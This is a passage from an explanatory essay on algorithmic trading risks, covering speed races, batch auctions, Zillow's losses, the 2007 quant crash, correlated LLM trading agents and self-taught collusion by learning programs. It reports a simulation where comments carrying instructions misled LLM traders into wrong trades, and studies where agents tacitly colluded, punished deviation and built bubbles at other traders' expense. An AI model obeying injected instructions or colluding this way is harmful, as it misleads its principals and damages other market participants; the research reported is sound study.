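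Aquilina and colleagues put total race profits at about £60 million a year in Britain and roughly $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure assumes that the link between trading volume and race profits in London holds elsewhere, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. It also measures profits, some of which pass from one trader to another. The waste is what firms spend on cables, satellite links and engineers to win the races.

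Few savers would notice the cost, which is about 0.5 basis points of the amount traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. Large investors have more reason to care, since the researchers estimate that eliminating these races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. No program in the race has a faulty target from its owner's point of view, because the programs make money by being fast. Competition makes them faster without making them more useful to anyone else.

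### Would auctions stop it?

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them at a single price. The four firms that wanted the stale offer at $10.02 would have to outbid one another instead of racing to arrive first. Their bids would push the price towards $10.05, and the market maker would usually have time to cancel the offer. A lead of five microseconds would matter only if the news came in the last five microseconds of a 100,000-microsecond interval.

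The best test so far was a change in the opposite direction. On 23 March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with similar Korean ones before and after the switch. Market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and the cost of trading rose. It rose most in heavily traded shares, where races are probably most common. In the least traded shares, market makers' other costs and profits fell by about as much as their losses rose, so investors paid roughly the same as before.

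Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) examines the same switch and reaches the opposite conclusion. According to the industry news site The Trade, the firm found narrower spreads, more stable prices and better liquidity under continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a large market maker and has an interest in the outcome. The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, so comparing Taiwan with Korea is safer than comparing Taiwan before and after, but that comparison is only reliable if the pandemic affected both countries similarly. Five seconds is also 50 times the interval that Budish and colleagues suggest, so Taiwan's experience is only a rough guide to their proposal.

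Auctions might have few drawbacks for investors. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, matched a sequence of orders from a continuous market in one-second auctions instead, which produced nearly the same trades and prices. One-minute auctions made crashes significantly less severe. Because exchanges still haven't widely adopted auctions, Jagannathan suggests that academic research may be missing something and calls for experiments to find out.

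Exchanges also have a commercial reason to keep continuous trading. They earn more when people trade more, and volume in Taiwan rose after the switch to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues think races for stale quotes probably caused much of the increase. An exchange that stopped the races would save its customers money but lose revenue, and competition between exchanges hasn't removed the races. In early 2021 only one American operator, Cboe, had permission to run batch auctions, and it planned to offer them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

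### Winning by overpaying

A firm that wins a speed race at least makes money from it. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated that value.

Suppose five buyers bid for a house worth $300,000, and each bids its own estimate. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $15,000. The highest of five errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations above zero, so the winner overpays by about $17,400 on average. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. It gets worse with more competition, as the average overpayment rises from about $8,500 with two bidders to $23,100 with ten. The best of several worthless trading strategies looks good for the same reason.

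A careful buyer can subtract $17,400 from its estimate before bidding. If all five buyers do this, the winner breaks even on average. If only one does, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3.5%, and it still overpays by about $10,000 when it wins, because it must beat four uncorrected bids. Its best option is to stop bidding until the others learn or run out of money, which is difficult for a manager whose target is the number of houses bought.

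A company can suffer from the winner's curse without bidding against anyone. Suppose it makes offers with the same errors to sellers who know exactly what their houses are worth. The sellers accept only the half of the offers that are too high, so the company overpays by an average of about $12,000 per house.

The American property website Zillow was exposed to this problem through Zillow Offers, a service that bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Such services use software to estimate prices so that they can make offers quickly. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow had bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down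 was about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter, or 8% of the average price of those it sold.

Bad luck on individual houses can't explain a loss of that size, because independent errors of $15,000 would average out to within about $150 of zero over 9,680 houses. Sellers may have accepted mainly the offers that were too high, or the forecasts may have shared an error, such as an assumption that prices would keep rising quickly. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated".

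The timing of Zillow's losses fits a shared error better than the winner's curse. The curse should cost money on every batch of houses, but Zillow's Homes division lost $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021 and $422 million in the third quarter. Rising prices could have hidden earlier losses from the curse, though. If prices rise by 1.5% a month, then after about four months a house bought for $17,400 too much is worth what the buyer paid. The accounts are consistent with both explanations, and both may be true.

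It is also unclear how much the model was to blame. Zillow's announcement gives no breakdown between errors in the forecasts and decisions by staff about how much to offer. If managers had raised good estimates to win more houses, the write-down would have looked much the same. Managers were certainly responsible for how fast the company bought. They bought more than three houses for each one they sold and ran short of capacity to renovate and resell them. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company had stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, citing a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints." In November, Zillow still expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on houses it had yet to buy, presumably under contracts it had already signed.

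Losses ended Zillow Offers, as the argument for competition predicts. But its managers stopped because they read the accounts and changed their minds, while the company still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. They also decided to cut a quarter of the company's more than 6,400 jobs.

### Costs that somebody else pays

Competition favours firms that make more profit after their own costs. A market maker can profit by offering a narrower spread, which also helps its customers, or by trading against stale quotes, which mostly doesn't help them. Programs can also profit by colluding to keep spreads wide, and funds by crowding into the same position, at least until they all try to sell. A firm's accounts don't separate these sources of profit, so pressure from rivals won't push it towards the useful ones unless customers can see the difference and take their business elsewhere.

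A fund manager can pay even less of the cost, because most of the money belongs to clients. Suppose a manager runs $100 million and keeps 20% of any gains. The strategy gains 10% in nine years out of ten and loses 95% in the other, so it loses 0.5% a year on average before fees. The manager collects $2 million in a good year and pays nothing towards the loss in a bad one. In any year, nine out of ten such managers will beat a rival who earns a steady 5%, and clients who choose by last year's return will move their money to those managers.

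## What happens when many systems trade on the same signals?

When clients move their money to last year's winners, other managers have a reason to copy the winning strategy. By 2007 many quant funds held similar portfolios, though few of their managers knew how similar. This is *crowding*, in which many traders hold similar positions for similar reasons. In the second week of August that year, these funds all lost heavily, at first on days when the overall stock market was rising.

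### The week of 6 August 2007

Most of the funds that lost money were *market-neutral*. Such a fund buys the shares that its model ranks highly and sells short an equal value of low-ranked shares, so the effects of a general rise or fall in the market should roughly cancel out. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects the losses that the *Wall Street Journal* reported. A key fund at Renaissance Technologies had lost 8.7% since the start of the month, and Tykhe Capital's largest hedge fund about 20%. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18% by 8 August. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week, and the bank's finance chief, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

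Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on more than 3,600 American shares. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, taking larger positions in those furthest from the average. It makes money if the previous day's moves reverse, as they often do after a big order has pushed a price too far. It loses money if the same shares keep falling for days, for example because somebody is gradually selling a large portfolio.

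| August 2007 | S&P 500 index | Simulated strategy | Strategy with a leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

When Khandani and Lo calculate leverage, they count both the shares a fund buys and the shares it shorts as assets. A fund with $25 million of its own that buys $100 million of shares and shorts another $100 million therefore has a leverage of 8. A 1% loss on $100 million costs it 4% of its own money.

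Over the whole week, the strategy lost only 0.43%, or 1.7% with a leverage of 8 if the fund kept its positions the same size. But a fund that cut its positions on Wednesday or Thursday took most of the losses and missed much of Friday's gain.

### Selling to stay within a limit

A fund that has borrowed may have to sell after a loss even if its managers think its shares have become cheap. Suppose, for simplicity, that a fund only buys shares, and has $100 million of its own money and $800 million of assets. The assets lose 3%, or $24 million. The fund still owes $700 million, so its own money falls to $76 million and its leverage rises from 8 to about 10. To get back to 8, it can hold only 8 × 76 = $608 million of assets. It has $776 million, so it must sell $168 million, more than a fifth of its remaining assets. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at L has to sell L − 1 dollars of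 assets for every dollar it loses, or $7 here.

Suppose ten such funds together hold $8 billion of the same shares, and every $80 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1%. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that each fund sells at the old price and the price drops afterwards.

| Round | Fall in price | Each fund's own money | Each fund's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | $76.0 million | $168 million |
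| 2 | 2.1% | $63.2 million | $89 million |
| 3 | 1.1% | $57.6 million | $40 million |
| 4 | 0.5% | $55.3 million | $16 million |
| All later rounds | 0.3% | $53.9 million | $10 million |

The original 3% fall grows to almost 7%, and each fund loses 46% of its money instead of 24%. If only one of the ten funds had borrowed, its sales would have lowered the price by about 0.2%, and it would have kept almost $75 million.

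Even a complete recovery in the price would leave the ten funds worse off. Each now holds $431 million of assets instead of $800 million, so it would regain only about $32 million and end with $86 million. Khandani and Lo found a similar pattern in August 2007. Investors who cut their risk during the month suffered most, while many who held on made money over the month as a whole.

When a market-neutral fund reduces its positions after losses, it sells the shares it owns, which lowers their price, and buys back the shares it has shorted, which raises theirs. Both price changes cause losses for any other fund with the same positions.

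### Why each fund's risk model looked sound

This kind of strategy looked very safe to a fund that judged risk by how much its returns had varied in the past. The simulated version's daily returns had a standard deviation of only 0.52% in 2006. It spread its money over thousands of shares and barely depended on the direction of the market. It had also come through August and September 1998 without obvious damage, while LTCM and other funds were hurriedly selling bonds in that period's crisis.

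The 6.85% loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations by the 2006 figure. If daily returns were independent and normally distributed, the chance of a loss that large in any given three days would be less than one in ten trillion. A wrong risk estimate explains the loss much better than bad luck does.

The past returns were a poor guide because they included no week in which a large fund with the same holdings had to sell quickly. Managers could not easily estimate that danger otherwise, since their rivals' positions and debts were secret. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with the deliberately absurd strategy of buying every stock with an odd identification number and shorting every stock with an even one. If several large funds do this and one has to liquidate, all the others lose money, regardless of whether the strategy was good.

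Real funds were similar because they searched the same historical data for patterns and often found the same ones, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well. Many also managed their risk with the same few commercial software packages, which gave them similar exposures.

Competition then shrank profits, which led funds to borrow more, a process Hall described in 2024. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998, before trading costs, but only 0.15% in 2006. To earn as much in 2006 as a fund with leverage of 2 had earned in 1998, a fund needed leverage of almost 8. The funds might all have been safer with less debt, but a manager who alone cut borrowing would have reported lower returns than the rest.

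Measured volatility had become a proxy for risk, but the funds' own trading weakened the link between the two. The funds bought what had fallen and sold what had risen, which smoothed out price movements and lowered measured volatility. The lower volatility seemed to justify more borrowing. This resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law, because the people relying on the measure were changing what it measured.

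The episode also poses a problem for Venables's case for controls. A cap on leverage and a rule to cut positions after a loss both protect a single fund. But when many funds with the same holdings follow such rules on the same day, the rules force sales that cause the next round of losses.

### Evidence for a sale that nobody outside saw

Khandani and Lo infer that the trouble began with the rapid, probably forced, sale of at least one large market-neutral portfolio. They rely on indirect evidence because they had no access to hedge funds' or lenders' records.

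No news on Tuesday or Wednesday could explain the losses. Share indexes rose on both days, so the seller was probably not unloading an ordinary portfolio of shares. The rebound on Friday suggests that the selling itself had moved prices, since bad news about the companies would have had a lasting effect. Losses were worst among some groups of medium-sized companies. These suit such funds best, because shares in the smallest companies are hard to trade in bulk and shares in the largest had offered little profit.

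The timing suggests why the shares were sold. Investment firms usually finish valuing their portfolios several days after a month ends, and July 2007 had been terrible for owners of American mortgage debt. A firm with large losses on that debt might well have sold its shares to raise cash, because shares were much easier to sell than the debt.

A year later, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to work out when the selling took place, in a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008). They simulated a faster version of the strategy, which bought the tenth of shares that had fallen most over the previous five minutes and shorted the tenth that had risen most. This strategy loses money when prices are under steady pressure in one direction. They also followed five portfolios built on well-known predictors, such as a company's book value relative to its share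 price, to see which kinds of shares were being sold.

They identified two bursts of selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August and the other from the opening of the market until about 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August. Other evidence suggests more gradual selling in July. By 26 July, a trade of a given size moved prices about 50% more than it had on 2 July. In early August, shares that ranked very high or very low on the five predictors also changed hands unusually often, as they would if funds trading on those predictors were shrinking.

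On 8 August the five-minute strategy lost money in every group of shares the researchers tried. They suspect that high-frequency funds, which had been acting as market makers with no duty to, lost money on Monday and Tuesday and withdrew. A momentum portfolio, which buys shares that have risen over the past year, would have lost about 31% on Wednesday and Thursday with a leverage of 8. Leverage between 4 and 10 was common among such funds.

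A trader who bought Wednesday's losers, shorted its winners and held the positions for five days would have made 8.2% without high leverage. Such an opportunity should attract competing traders, and by Friday it apparently had, but funds that had to meet a limit on Wednesday night could not wait two days.

Trading records cannot show why someone sold. Prices move the same way whether a lender demands repayment or a cautious manager decides to borrow less. Khandani and Lo concede that several managers may have decided to borrow less at the same time, and they call their conclusions "indirect, tentative, and speculative". The evidence that similar funds suffered from one another's selling is much stronger than the evidence about who sold first or why.

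### Errors that do not average out

The funds of 2007 came to resemble one another through years of separate work, but trading agents that run on the same few language models might be alike from the start. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) explains how such similarity could matter and tests the idea in simulations. Andrew Lo, who had studied the 2007 losses with Khandani, co-wrote the paper.

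Each agent's order can be divided into two parts. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. One part of the order responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards $120. The other part, the residual, responds to anything else, such as a recent trend, the tone of the news or how much cash the agent has left. The residual need not be a mistake, but it can move the price away from the share's value.

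If the residuals are unrelated, one agent's unnecessary purchase tends to cancel out another's unnecessary sale. To see what happens when they are related, suppose there are N agents, each residual has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average residual adds up N variances and N(N − 1) pairs, all divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows, because the second doesn't contain N. It is as though each residual had a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ² and a common part with variance ρσ². The private parts average out, but the common part is the same for every agent, so averaging over more agents doesn't reduce it.

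If σ² = 1 and the residuals are uncorrelated, increasing the number of agents from ten to a thousand reduces the variance of the average from 0.1 to 0.001. If the residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the same increase reduces it only from 0.55 to 0.5005.

### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, that differed in the gap between price and value, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. Then they removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value explained, and measured how closely the residuals matched for each pair of models.

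Residuals matched more closely in pairs of models with higher average capability. The researchers measured capability with two general measures unrelated to trading, a ranking based on users' preferences and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Together with whether the two models came from the same company, the first measure explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs (t = 3.94) and the second explained 58% (t = 4.88). For all the models together, the floor ρσ² was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, so the correlation was roughly 0.5.

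These statistics make the trend look more certain than it is. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, mostly small ones, so each model appears in six pairs and a single unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. An appendix lists eight models, with no explanation of the difference.

The trend may also have a less worrying explanation. A weak model that gives erratic answers will not match any other model closely, even if it has the same general leanings. Stronger models might match each other better only because their answers are less noisy. In that case ρ would rise while σ² fell, and the effect on the market would depend on their product. If ρ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² halved from 0.02 to 0.01, the floor would stay at 0.006. Ross and colleagues recognise that the floor rises only if correlation grows faster than variance shrinks, but they don't report how the floor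 changes with capability.

They also found that models from the same company were not significantly more alike, and concluded that using models from more companies would miss the main cause of similarity. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The eight listed models come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

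### A market full of copies

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of one language model, which saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. The others bought and sold at random. After each round, the price rose if traders had bought more than they sold and fell if they had sold more.

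When the information was sound, replacing random traders with language models steadily reduced the average gap between price and value. This held for all three models tested. Because the agents responded to the same gap by trading in the same direction, the price reached its new value sooner. The models that placed larger orders for a given gap did best.

In another version, every agent read in eight comments each round that the estimate of value was 25–30% too high. The comments included an instruction to trade on the lower figure. When the true value was 120 and the price was 105, an agent that believed the comments would put the value between about 92 and 96, and sell instead of buy. In a market of only language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. When the eight comments were vague and contradictory instead, the agents still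 traded in the right direction every time.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Average error with sound information | Orders in the right direction with misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 2.10 | 42% |

The most capable of the three models did worst in both versions, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. In the version with misleading comments, it may have done worst because it was the best at following instructions, since the comments included instructions as well as claims. A well-built agent should not treat an analyst's note in a real news feed as an instruction.

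Ross and colleagues ran each market only five times with sound information and three times with comments. They filled each market with copies of one model, and nobody in it could profit by betting against those copies. In a real market, a better-informed trader could buy an asset worth 120 for 105, though August 2007 suggests that such traders may take several days to arrive.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of using similar models from the effect of giving them the same comments. No version gave different comments to different agents or mixed several models in one market. The experiment shows that one false story can mislead a whole market of language models, but not how much of the damage came from the models' similarity.

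### When identical agents disagree

Copies of the same language model don't always act alike. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares reinforcement learners with LLM agents in a game about a run on an investment fund. The views in the paper are theirs, not the bank's.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because quick sales are costly, and the investors who stay bear that cost. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

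(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. If θ is 0.6 and nobody redeems, staying pays 1.2. If the 29 other active investors all redeem, it pays only 0.79. The break-even point is 20 redemptions, so the right choice depends on what the others will do. This is true whenever θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range an investor should always redeem, and above it an investor should always stay.

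The reinforcement learners used Q-learning, and after 500,000 rounds of practice they agreed almost perfectly. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher.

Anand and colleagues then made θ the probability that the fund would pay investors who stayed. If it failed, they got nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, but the learners now redeemed in almost every situation, even in many where staying was clearly better. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a learner correctly values staying at 1.6. If it gives each new outcome a weight of one tenth, five failures in a row lower its estimate to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the learner switches to redeeming and rarely tries staying again. Its estimate therefore stays too low, and its redemptions reduce the payoff for everyone who remains. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*, after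 Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too.

The LLM agents were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, run with its randomness setting at zero. They calculated average payoffs, so the risk of failure made almost no difference to them. But when θ was in the middle range, copies with identical instructions made different choices. The researchers used another language model to classify the agents' written reasoning. Some agents had assumed that the others would stay, some that the others would redeem, and some that both were equally likely. The instructions gave no reason to prefer any of these assumptions.

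The agents became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. They all then reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and they chose nearly the same cutoff. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, presents such private information as a possible remedy for unpredictable behaviour and mentions circuit breakers as another safeguard.

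Both kinds of agent had the same goal, so the goal alone can't explain why only the learners pulled out of a healthy fund. The learners made this mistake because they stopped collecting evidence about the option they had abandoned. However, the result comes from a very simple kind of learner, and the comparison includes only one language model. That model played three rounds and received the exact payoff formula, which real investors never get.

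The agents in the fund game seem to disagree too much, while those in Ross's market seem to agree too much. Their instructions explain much of the difference. The answer is obvious to an agent that sees a price of 100 and an estimated value of 120, or that receives eight comments recommending the same trade. An agent in the fund game has to guess what 29 others will do. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers to each scenario when they compared models, which removes much of the variation that could make individual agents differ in practice.

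### When similarity steadies a market

Similar traders steady a market when their shared beliefs are roughly right and they have enough money to act on them. Ross's agents brought the price back to the asset's value faster because they agreed. Quant funds did something similar before 2007 by buying shares that others had sold in a hurry.

Traders who act on false information can cause a crash, but so can traders who are right about prices. The rebound on 10 August suggests that many quant funds had been right about what their shares were worth. They sold because of their debts and risk limits, and they reached those limits together because their holdings were alike. Ross and colleagues found a milder version of this in their simulation. Much of the residual behaviour that agents had in common arose because they all started with the same cash and shares, and so ran out of one or the other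 at about the same time.

Mixing different models would therefore help only up to a point. Ross and colleagues divide the residual variance into parts due to a model's family, circumstances everyone shares, and differences peculiar to each agent. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. As the number of agents from one family grows, the variance of their average falls towards 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. With equal numbers from four unrelated families, it falls towards 0.4 / 4 + 0.3 = 0.4. Adding more families cannot bring it below 0.3, because agents from every family read the same news and face the same limits. Reducing that part requires agents with different information, amounts of debt or deadlines for selling.

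Central banks have begun to study these questions with their own simulations. *Project Logos* (2026) is a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In a simulated market, the researchers will compare asset managers that follow fixed rules with ones that run on language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. According to the project's poster, they will also examine how the agents amplify movements under stress and whether outside interventions can change their behaviour. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing, with a proof of concept and a report planned.

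The simulation would need to let managers borrow in order to reproduce a week like that of August 2007. Managers without debt who have lost 3% can hold their positions until prices recover on Friday.

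## Do learning systems find collusion and manipulation by themselves?

The quant funds of 2007 hurt one another by accident. Learning programs in the same market might instead protect one another's profits at other traders' expense, even if nobody designed them to. Economists have tested this mainly with Q-learning. Collusion is possible because the estimates in a Q-learner's table include the profit it can expect later.

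### How a Q-learner counts the future

After each action, the program updates one entry in its table:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × best Q(s′)]

Here s is the situation, x is the action, π is the profit from it, and s′ is the next situation. Best Q(s′) is the highest entry for s′. The weight α sets how much one new experience counts, and ρ, a number below 1, makes later profit count less than immediate profit.

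Suppose a program distinguishes only two situations, "calm" if the price moved little in the last round and "jumpy" if it moved a lot. Let α be 0.1 and ρ be 0.95. In a calm market, the entries for a small and a large order are both 100, while the highest entry for a jumpy market is 80. A small order earns 5 and leaves the market calm, so the bracket is 5 + 0.95 × 100 = 100 and the entry stays at 100. A large order earns 8 but makes the market jumpy, so the bracket is 8 + 0.95 × 80 = 84 and the entry falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 84 = 98.4.

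The program now ranks the small order above the large one, although the large one earned more at the time. It has no information about why volatile markets pay badly, which could be because another program trades aggressively in them.

### The profit from holding back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learners into a simulated market that extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. A new asset trades in each round, and two speculators know exactly what it is worth. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A third group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price, which rises as people buy.

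Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit that a speculator buys raises the price by $1.

| Units bought | Rise in price | First speculator earns | Second speculator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

In the competitive outcome, each speculator buys four units, because neither can gain by changing its order alone. As a cartel, they would maximise their joint profit by buying three each. But if one buys three, the other does best by buying 4.5, so a cartel needs a way to discourage cheating.

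The outcome matters to other traders because the price is a worse guide to what the asset is worth when the speculators hold back. It then covers only $6 of the $12 gap, compared with $8 when they compete.

### Punishment in a quiet market

When there was little random trading, the two learners' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. They earned roughly 10% more than competitive speculators would have.

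Dou and colleagues then forced one learner to place a larger order for a single round. It made more money in that round, but in the next round both learners traded aggressively and both lost. They soon returned to smaller orders. An unexpected random order worth 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on the next round, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all triggered aggressive trading of about the same strength. When the researchers removed the previous price from the learners' information, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that reactions to past prices sustained it.

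The learners reached this point without reasoning about each other. Early in training, both place random orders, and large orders do well. Later, both place large orders all the time and earn little, so the values for large orders in their tables fall. Small orders eventually have the higher value after a modest price move, but large orders still have the higher value after a big one. An observer would call the large orders after a big move punishment, but the program places them only because they have the higher value in its table.

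This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second, that is more than three years of trading days at the low end and more than 8,000 years at the high end. In workshop slides that share the paper's title, Yang (2025) asked whether anyone trains a trading program for that long, and whether firms have enough data when market conditions keep changing. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds already train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. But a rival in the real market may behave quite differently from the one in the simulator. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of research on price-setting programs, describes an experiment in which collusion broke down when researchers moved the learners from their training environment to the market.

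### Timid programs in a noisy market

Dou and colleagues also ran the market with random orders a thousand times larger. A learner could infer almost nothing about its rival from the price, and neither learner reacted when the other placed a larger order. Both still earned more than competitive speculators.

The example above shows why. Suppose one speculator buys three units, and noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell six. If the other also buys three, it earns either nothing or $36. If it buys 4.5, it either loses $6.75 or earns $47.25. The larger order is better on average, $20.25 against $18, but its results vary more. After some bad luck, its entry drops below that of the smaller order, and the program stops choosing it. When good luck inflates an entry, the program keeps choosing that order, and its average results bring the entry back down.

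This is the hot stove effect again. It hurt everyone in the investment fund game, but here each program's excessive caution raises the other's profit. Dou and colleagues call this route to high profits "artificial stupidity" and the punishment route "artificial intelligence".

The results also suggest a way to tell the two kinds of collusion apart. Making the learners less patient, by lowering ρ, reduced collusion in the quiet market, where the threat of later losses sustained it, but made almost no difference in the noisy market.

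Both routes left prices further from the asset's value and made the market less liquid, meaning that a random order disturbed the market maker's holdings more. Restricting the programs' memory might prevent punishment, but the researchers warn that it could make the excessive caution worse.

Competition should correct caution more easily than it corrects punishment. A firm that repaired its program's estimates could place larger orders and take profit from a timid rival, which would not respond. The same change would lose money against a rival that punishes. One known repair is to update the entries for orders the program did not place, using an estimate of what they would have earned. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that this removed the bias.

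Tran and Yu also tested Q-learners for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one trader to deviate in the copy and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. At ordinary noise the rival did not react, and the deviating trader gained 23% of a competitive round's profit. With a tenth of that noise the rival reacted, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. Their market has no investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues also found no punishment when such investors were scarce. Learned punishment therefore seems to need fairly special conditions in trading, while excessive caution arises more easily.

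### How much depends on the set-up?

Concern about self-taught collusion began with shop prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that Q-learners setting prices came to charge more than competitive firms would. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, then gradually returned to the high price. Tran and Yu reproduced this punishment in the same game and found that the rival answered each price cut with one about 1.3 times as large.

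Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) criticize this work most directly in *Artificial Collusion*. They find that Q-learners reach collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm, and object that the experiments commit every competitor to the same algorithm. A real firm could switch to another program if its current one earned poor profits for years.

Whether learning systems collude also depends on the details of the algorithm. According to the 2025 review, Q-learners that keep trying enough random prices do not collude, and there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes work in which learners kept prices near the monopoly level if they updated their estimates only for the actions they took, but priced competitively if they also updated their estimates for the actions they didn't take. Dou and colleagues found collusion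 across a broad range of learning speeds and exploration rates, but all within one family of algorithms.

Dou and colleagues also tested markets with between two and nine speculators. In the quiet market, the extra profit shrank once there were four or more, and in the noisy market it shrank across the whole range. Many real markets have far more than nine informed traders, but a few firms often dominate a particular activity, as six did in the speed races in London.

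A newer experiment answers some of these objections. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of neural networks as execution algorithms. Each network had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps at the best price it could get. Competition gives both a reason to sell early, before the other pushes the price down. But all ten trained pairs sold slowly at first and got better prices than competitive sellers would have.

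The researchers then forced one program to make a larger first sale. The other responded by selling more in the next four steps. As a result, the first program lost more than it had gained, while the second lost almost nothing on average. Training took 400,000 rounds (40,000 sales of ten steps each), a fiftieth as many as the shortest run in the Q-learning experiment.

That weakens the objection about training time, but the researchers had removed nearly all random price movement, so each program could detect the other's sales almost perfectly. They tested one kind of deviation between two programs. They report that punishment worked in all 10,000 test cases, but repeated tests of the same pair gave nearly identical results, so the evidence amounts to ten pairs, each tested in both directions.

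The punishment itself could be a hazard, because a program that sells faster whenever the price suggests that someone else is selling might also speed up in a general sell-off. The experiment didn't test that.

### Selling to trend-followers

Collusion of this kind keeps a price from moving far enough. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a second paper by the same three economists (presented by Dou, 2026), studies programs that push prices too far. Its simulated market includes trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen, and other traders who would correct a wrong price but have limited means to do so. The speculators are learners that can plan, meaning they predict how today's order will change the situations they face later.

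Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. Two speculators buy heavily and push the price to $114. Trend-followers then buy too, which raises it to $120. The speculators sell to them while the price falls back to $110. If the speculators bought at an average of $107 and sold at $115, they make $8 a share, mostly from people who took a rising price as a sign of value.

Coordinating this is harder than placing small orders. At $120, each speculator would like to sell before the other does, so the temptation to cheat is greatest when the most money is at stake. If one of them cheats early, no bubble forms and the other can do little to punish the cheater. The learners still built and unwound bubbles together, without communicating, when trend-following was strong, and they did so through a more complicated version of the price trigger.

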